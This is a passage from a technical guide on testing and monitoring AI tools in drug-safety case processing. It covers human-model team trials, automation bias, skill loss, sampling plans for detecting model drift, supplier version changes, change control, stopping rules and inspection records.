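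### Testing the person and the model together

Measuring a model's recall and a reviewer's recall separately does not show how well the two perform together. CIOMS says that systems meant to support human decisions should be tested as a team with the people who use them, and that pharmacovigilance has little experience with such tests. It names several difficulties. Staff differ in skill and in how they like to work. Experts in signal detection already know the historical signals. And if the team is supposed to do better than experts alone, it is hard to decide whose answers to use as the reference standard.

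Most of these problems don't arise with the seriousness flag. The company can test on new reports, and a panel with unlimited time and the ward's later answers can set a better standard than any single processor. The company then randomly assigns similar reports to staff alone, the model alone, or staff with the model, and compares the results. Without the model-alone arm, the doctors' trial would have shown only that doctors did about as well with the model as without it, which would have seemed harmless.

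*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a useful measure of automation bias, taken from a review by Goddard and colleagues. Testers count how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong output from the system. Suppose reviewers record their own answers on 200 reports that the model got wrong, and 150 of those answers are right. If they change 30 of the 150 after seeing the model's flag, the model has overturned 20% of their correct judgements. To measure the model's benefit as well as its harm, the company also needs to count the wrong answers that reviewers corrected after seeing the model's output.

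The test must also keep errors rare. The plan for the seriousness flag gives processors 93 serious reports that the model missed, mixed with non-serious ones. If half the reports in the test were serious, the low-prevalence research suggests that processors would catch more of them than in their daily work. A separate test with 1 serious report in 200 would take about 18,600 reports and 930 hours of reading. Planting the 93 in twelve weeks of ordinary work, with the same technical block as for other planted reports, adds much less work. This roughly doubles the share of serious reports in the pile, to 1 in 100, which is still low.

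This design measures the team's overall performance but can't reliably measure that of individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each receives about nine planted reports, and someone who catches all nine could still have a true miss rate of 28%. A ranking of staff based on these figures would mostly reflect chance.

### Loss of expertise

Reviewers can catch a model's errors only if they know what a correctly processed case looks like, and most learned that by processing cases. CIOMS expects automation to make some roles obsolete and reduce the size, diversity and experience of the workforce, much as moving work to cheaper countries has done. It also expects new and more interesting work in testing and overseeing models, for which staff will need training in data science as well as drug safety.

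The loss of skill is a prediction, and CIOMS does not provide measurements of it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* also bases its warning about trainees' weakening judgement largely on opinion papers and surveys. The mechanism is still plausible. Someone who joins the company in 2030 may never write a narrative from scratch. They would learn what belongs in one from the model's drafts, and so would learn to leave out whatever the model habitually omits.

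The loss of capacity when the model is unavailable is easier to calculate. At 51 minutes per case, the figure from the GPT-4 trial, processing 100,000 reports a year by hand takes roughly 41 people. If the company uses the model's 39% time saving to cut the team to 25, then during an outage the team can process only about 235 of the 385 reports that arrive each day. After two weeks, about 1,500 reports are waiting, 300 of them serious. CIOMS wants AI components included in the company's business continuity plan, and that plan has to specify who will process these reports.

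A company can help staff keep some of their skill by having them process a random share of reports without the model. If the share is 5%, this adds about 1,700 hours of work a year compared with using the model on every report. It also gives the company an up-to-date measure of human performance, as long as someone scores those cases too.

### Whether people should go on checking everything

The argument for having people check every report is that they can catch errors that nothing else would. Even an inattentive reviewer who reads the source has some chance of noticing a liver failure that the model missed. Several reviewers are also less likely than a single model to miss the same kind of report every time, and the published studies don't report a miss rate for serious reports low enough to justify going without human review.

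The objection is that full checking can be a formality. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, the company spends 4,020 hours a year on checking and still leaves 240 serious reports misclassified, while its procedures state that a qualified person approved each one. Staff could use those hours to phone wards for missing facts. Noren makes the related point that the fair comparison is with people who get hungry, bored and distracted at work, not with perfect ones.

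This objection gets stronger as models improve. If the model's recall rises to 99.8%, only 40 serious reports are left in the non-serious pile, or 1 in 2,000. Reviewers who still caught 40% of them would find 16, or one for every 250 hours of reading, and they would probably catch fewer because the errors are so much rarer. The company considered a missed case worth ten hours of reading, or a hundred for a new drug, so by its own standard, checking the whole pile would no longer be worthwhile.

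The two sides disagree more about two numbers than about values. The first is the share of serious reports that the model marks as non-serious, and the second is the share of these errors that reviewers catch when errors are as frequent as in real use. Most companies know neither. Until a company has measured both, it should have a person read the source of every report that the model marks as non-serious, because it has no other evidence that those reports are classified correctly. It can then stop full review for groups of reports in which reviewers find almost no errors and tests with planted errors show that they would have noticed them. If reviewers miss the planted errors, the company has to fix the review before it stops, even if the correction log is empty.

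## How to keep a deployed system reliable

An acceptance test covers one version of a model and the reports from one period, but the model and the reports can both change after launch. CIOMS therefore divides the time after release into "hyper-care", a period of intensive observation, and routine use. Problems in either phase can mean reworking the system.

### From launch to reduced checking

The safest way to begin is to run the model alongside staff. Staff sort every report as before, the model sorts the same reports without affecting how they are handled, and a senior assessor settles disagreements. In four weeks, the example company would compare about 1,500 serious reports. It would also find practical faults, such as scanned attachments that never reach the model. The comparison misses cases where staff and the model make the same mistake, so the assessor should also read a random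 sample of the reports on which they agree.

Next, processors see the model's flags and check each one against the source. The company can later reduce these checks for some groups of reports, but it has to set the criteria for doing so before it sees the results. Suppose 0.5% of the reports that the model marks non-serious are in fact serious, which is about the highest rate the test plan allows. A monthly sample of 500 of these reports contains 2.5 misses on average, but none in 8% of months. A manager who waits for a month with no misses before cutting the checks has a 64% chance of getting one within a year, even if the model never improves.

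A better criterion specifies the group of reports and the evidence required. For example, the company might stop full checking of doctors' reports in English about long-established drugs once assessors have reread 3,000 of the non-serious flags and found no serious report. By the rule of three, the company could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of these flags are wrong. If the group has 8,000 such flags a year, that could still mean eight missed cases, out of the 20 that the company accepts for all its reports. It therefore can't stop full checking for many groups on evidence of this strength. The rereading takes 150 hours, and full checking of the group takes 400 hours a year.

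The AI translation project in the CIOMS report has been slower to reduce human checking. Its translators have checked every text since 2021. Fewer than 10% of the texts now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample, with a size that depends on the language. The correction rate is a weak basis for that decision because, like BLEU, it does not show how serious the errors are.

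### What a monthly sample can detect

The example company's model marks about 6,700 reports a month as non-serious, and at a rate of 0.5% about 33 of them are serious. An assessor rereads 500 at random and raises an alarm on finding six or more misses. With an expected 2.5, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2! + 2.5³/3! + 2.5⁴/4! + 2.5⁵/5!) ≈ 4%.

If the error rate doubles to 1%, the expected number of misses is 5 and the chance of an alarm is only 38%. Setting the alarm at five misses would raise that chance to 56%, but the alarm would also go off in 11% of normal months.

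| Reports reread | Alarm at | False alarm | Doubling detected | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 6 | 4% | 38% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 3% | 54% | 50 hours |
| 1,500 at random | 13 | 4% | 73% | 75 hours |
| 3,000 at random | 23 | 3% | 92% | 150 hours |
| 500 from the least certain fifth | 13 | 4% | 73% | 25 hours |

Pooling three monthly samples of 500 gives the same figures as one sample of 1,500. The main benefit over testing each month separately is fewer false alarms. Three separate monthly tests would detect a lasting doubling 77% of the time, but they would have a 12% chance of at least one false alarm during the quarter.

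The last row assumes, as in the earlier example, that the 20% of non-serious flags with the lowest confidence contain 60% of the misses. Sampling from those flags finds three times as many misses per hour as random sampling. It doesn't help if the model starts making mistakes with high confidence, so the company should also keep a random sample.

Small groups of reports need their own samples. Suppose 2% of the reports flagged as non-serious involve a new vaccine, and a tenth of those are actually serious. The random sample of 500 would include about ten of the vaccine's reports and raise an alarm in only 14% of months. Reading all 134 of the vaccine's flagged reports takes less than seven hours and should find about 13 serious ones.

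The company needs these samples even while processors check everything, because the correction log contains only the errors that processors catch. If the model's misses double while the share that processors catch falls from 70% to 35%, processors still log the same 23 corrections a month.

### A validated system without routine control

In another CIOMS use case, a regulator searches for duplicate reports with a system that has no such routine. The regulator held more than 28 million reports and received about 8,000 new ones a day. With an academic partner, it built software that compares pairs of reports, groups likely duplicates and keeps the most representative report in each group. The statistical search for signals leaves out the others.

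The developers tested the software over several years. An early version found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological medicines, with few false matches in either set. After the developers improved it, medical reviewers labelled 2,300 reports for a final validation. The software outperformed the regulator's existing methods and went into use. By 30 July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports. However, CIOMS notes that "a solid QA plan is not yet in place". Nobody had investigated how the software affected signal detection, and some responsibilities for routine use were still unassigned.

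Reviewers see the groups when they study a series of cases, but they choose the series that interest them, so what they see is not a random sample. The regulator was also planning periodic audits. If the software wrongly removed one report in 1,000, the statistics would lose about 2,900 real reports a year. The gap between 77% and 13% is a good reason to expect performance to vary by product type. A modest routine check would be to draw 300 removed reports each month and compare each with the report it supposedly copies. Finding no errors would put the share of wrong removals below 1%.

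### Changes in the incoming reports

A model's performance can get worse even if its software doesn't change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* identifies changes in the patients and in how common the outcome is as the two main causes. It describes a widely used sepsis warning program that raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic and probably disrupted care.

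A new drug or vaccine can bring both changes to a safety department. A change in prevalence alone can set off the monthly alarm. If the share of serious reports rises from 20% to 30% and recall stays at 98%, the share of non-serious flags that are wrong rises from 0.5% to 0.85%. Because the model then misses more serious reports, the company needs more checking or a lower threshold for flagging a report as serious, rather than a retrained model.

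Dictionaries also change. MedDRA is updated twice a year, and after an update a model may keep choosing an old, vague term when a precise new one is available. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes prediction models that deteriorated from 2020, when new diagnosis codes for the pandemic altered the data.

Changes in forms and languages cause more obvious failures. If a partner company's new form replaces the words "admitted to hospital" with a tick box that the input program ignores, the model receives no record of the admission. Launching a drug in Finland may bring hundreds of reports in Finnish, which the acceptance test barely covered.

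A model's performance doesn't always decline after deployment. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of clinical tools that will fail. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, a hospital tool for blood cultures stayed within its statistical control limits for a year, although 328 of its patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. Those limits applied to overall scores, which would barely change if the tool failed in one small group.

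### Changes by the supplier

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists several things a supplier can change: the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the way the software splits text into fragments, the hidden standing instructions and the software that runs the model.

The test closest to drug safety comes from a heart trial in China. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on three dates with the transcripts of 321 follow-up calls. The task was to determine whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication, and whether the speaker was the patient.

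| Date of test | Agreement with experts | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Between the first and last tests, the share of missed "yes" answers more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%. Anyone who tracked only agreement would not have seen this increase, because agreement was the same in both tests. These figures pool all five questions, so the change for deaths and hospital stays alone may have been smaller or larger.

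Newer versions can also be better. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's score on multiple-choice questions for the UK medical licensing exam rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024. But a more knowledgeable model may still use a different threshold between "serious" and "non-serious". *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that the strictness of marking changed in all five version comparisons, in no consistent direction.

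After a model is replaced, rewriting the prompt may not restore the old decision threshold. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The gap between them stayed at 43 percentage points or more under every change to the instructions that the study tried. A company that swaps models should therefore expect to reset its threshold using test data.

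Requesting a fixed, dated model version prevents many unexpected changes in behavior, though perhaps not all. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent identical prompts about start-up investments to a dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The overall pattern of bias differed, although no single effect passed the strictest test, and the first round had not recorded which model the supplier reported using. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from one dated GPT-4o version in May and June 2026. It attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but outsiders can't confirm this, and the evidence is eight runs per month.

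Model withdrawal is the more certain problem. Suppliers retired two of the four models in Facchini's first round within a year and withdrew a third from the service he used. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with version 3.8. Notice periods ranged from zero to six months.

### Change control

As far as possible, the company should leave everything it froze for the acceptance test unchanged. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also recommends a separate session for each case, so that one report can't influence the next. The software should record the model name the supplier returns with every answer and stop if that name differs from the approved one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a model with published weights on the company's own computers is fixed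 by definition. Such a model can still become outdated as the incoming reports change.

CIOMS suggests rerunning a fixed set of known cases whenever the system changes. The example company can use the 1,000 or so serious reports from its acceptance test, which can be scored again without anyone rereading them. If the model missed 12 at acceptance and misses 24 now, something has changed. The company should also run the set weekly, in case a supplier changes something without notice.

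Engineers need to compare the answers case by case, because a new version may also miss 12 reports, but different ones. They can't save effort by rerunning only the doubtful cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that predicts in every setting which answers an update will break. The known cases never change, so they don't show how a version handles new drugs or new forms.

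Medical device regulators have a tool for changes that a company can foresee. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA describe a "predetermined change control plan" for devices that use machine learning. It sets out the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing each one, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. CIOMS says only that the principles "might conceivably be applied" in pharmacovigilance, so such a plan gives a drug company no advance approval. It does settle the tests before anybody is in a hurry. For the seriousness flag and the coding tool, it might look like this:

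| Planned change | Test before use | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New MedDRA version | Update the lists of acceptable terms and rerun the coding cases | Every report coded to a new or changed term |
| New prompt wording | Known cases, then new reports | All non-serious flags for a month |
| New language | At least 150 serious reports in that language | People set the flag until the model passes |
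| New model version | The whole acceptance test on new reports, then parallel running | All non-serious flags, until the criteria for reducing checks are met again |

For the last row, the company needs about 18 days to receive 5,000 new reports, and its assessors need 500 hours to read them. The company won't have time for this if its supplier gives no notice, so it needs either a second model that has already passed or enough people to do the work without a model.

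### When the system fails

A company should write its stopping rules before launch, with one threshold for investigating the system and a higher one for halting it. Six misses in the monthly sample of 500 could trigger an investigation. Ten could halt automatic flagging at once, since a model with the expected error rate would produce ten or more in only about one month in 3,600. An unapproved model name, or a clearly described death marked non-serious, should also halt flagging, regardless of the number of misses.

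After a halt, the team has to find the affected reports by searching the logs for the model version, language or form involved, back to the last date on which a check showed normal performance. The slower the detection, the more reports the team has to reread. With the sample of 500, a doubled error rate lasts 2.6 months on average before an alarm. By then the model has marked about 17,400 reports as non-serious, some 174 of them wrongly, and rereading them all takes 870 hours. With the sample of 3,000, the figures are about 7,300 reports, 73 errors and 365 hours. The larger sample takes an extra 125 hours every month, so it saves working time overall only if failures are frequent. The better reason to use it is that about 100 serious reports would otherwise wait longer.

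The team can use an earlier version or a second model to decide the reading order, but people should read the whole affected set. The company sends each serious case to the regulators immediately. Finding a case late does not restart its deadline, so if a processor finds the nurse's email on 20 August, the report is already 65 days late. The company sends the report with the true receipt date, documents the cause, phones the ward for the missing facts, and tells the signal analysts that their earlier counts for Velmarin were too low.

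While the model is out of service, people have to do its work, and the continuity plan should list which tasks come first. Staff should read each new message for signs of a serious event before they turn to coding and narratives. The team retrains the model later, once they know what caused the failure. Rehearsing the plan, for instance by working without the model one day each quarter, shows whether it is realistic.

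### Records for an inspector

CIOMS expects inspectors to look increasingly at AI documentation, performance figures and governance. EMA has not yet published its guidance on this, so the list below combines the records CIOMS names with those produced by the procedures above.

| Inspector's question | Record |
|---|---|
| Where does the company use AI? | Entry in the pharmacovigilance system master file, with suppliers and versions |
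| Why did it accept the risk? | Risk assessment and error limits, with dates and reasons |
| Did the system pass its test? | Test plan, test reports, reference answers, results and departures from the plan |
| Why do people no longer check some reports? | The criterion, the date it was set, the evidence and the signature |
| Does the system still work? | Monthly samples, weekly runs of the known cases, and every alarm, including false ones |
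| What has changed since launch? | Change log with tests, approvals and the way back to the earlier version |
| What happened to this report? | Original message, model version, prompt, settings, raw output, and each person's edits with times |
| What did the company do about a failure? | Incident log, list of affected reports, submission dates and corrective action |
| Who is responsible, and can they manage without the model? | Named people, training records, continuity plan and results of the last rehearsal |

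The company has to store the raw output when the model produces it, because nobody can run the nurse's email through the model again once the supplier has retired it.
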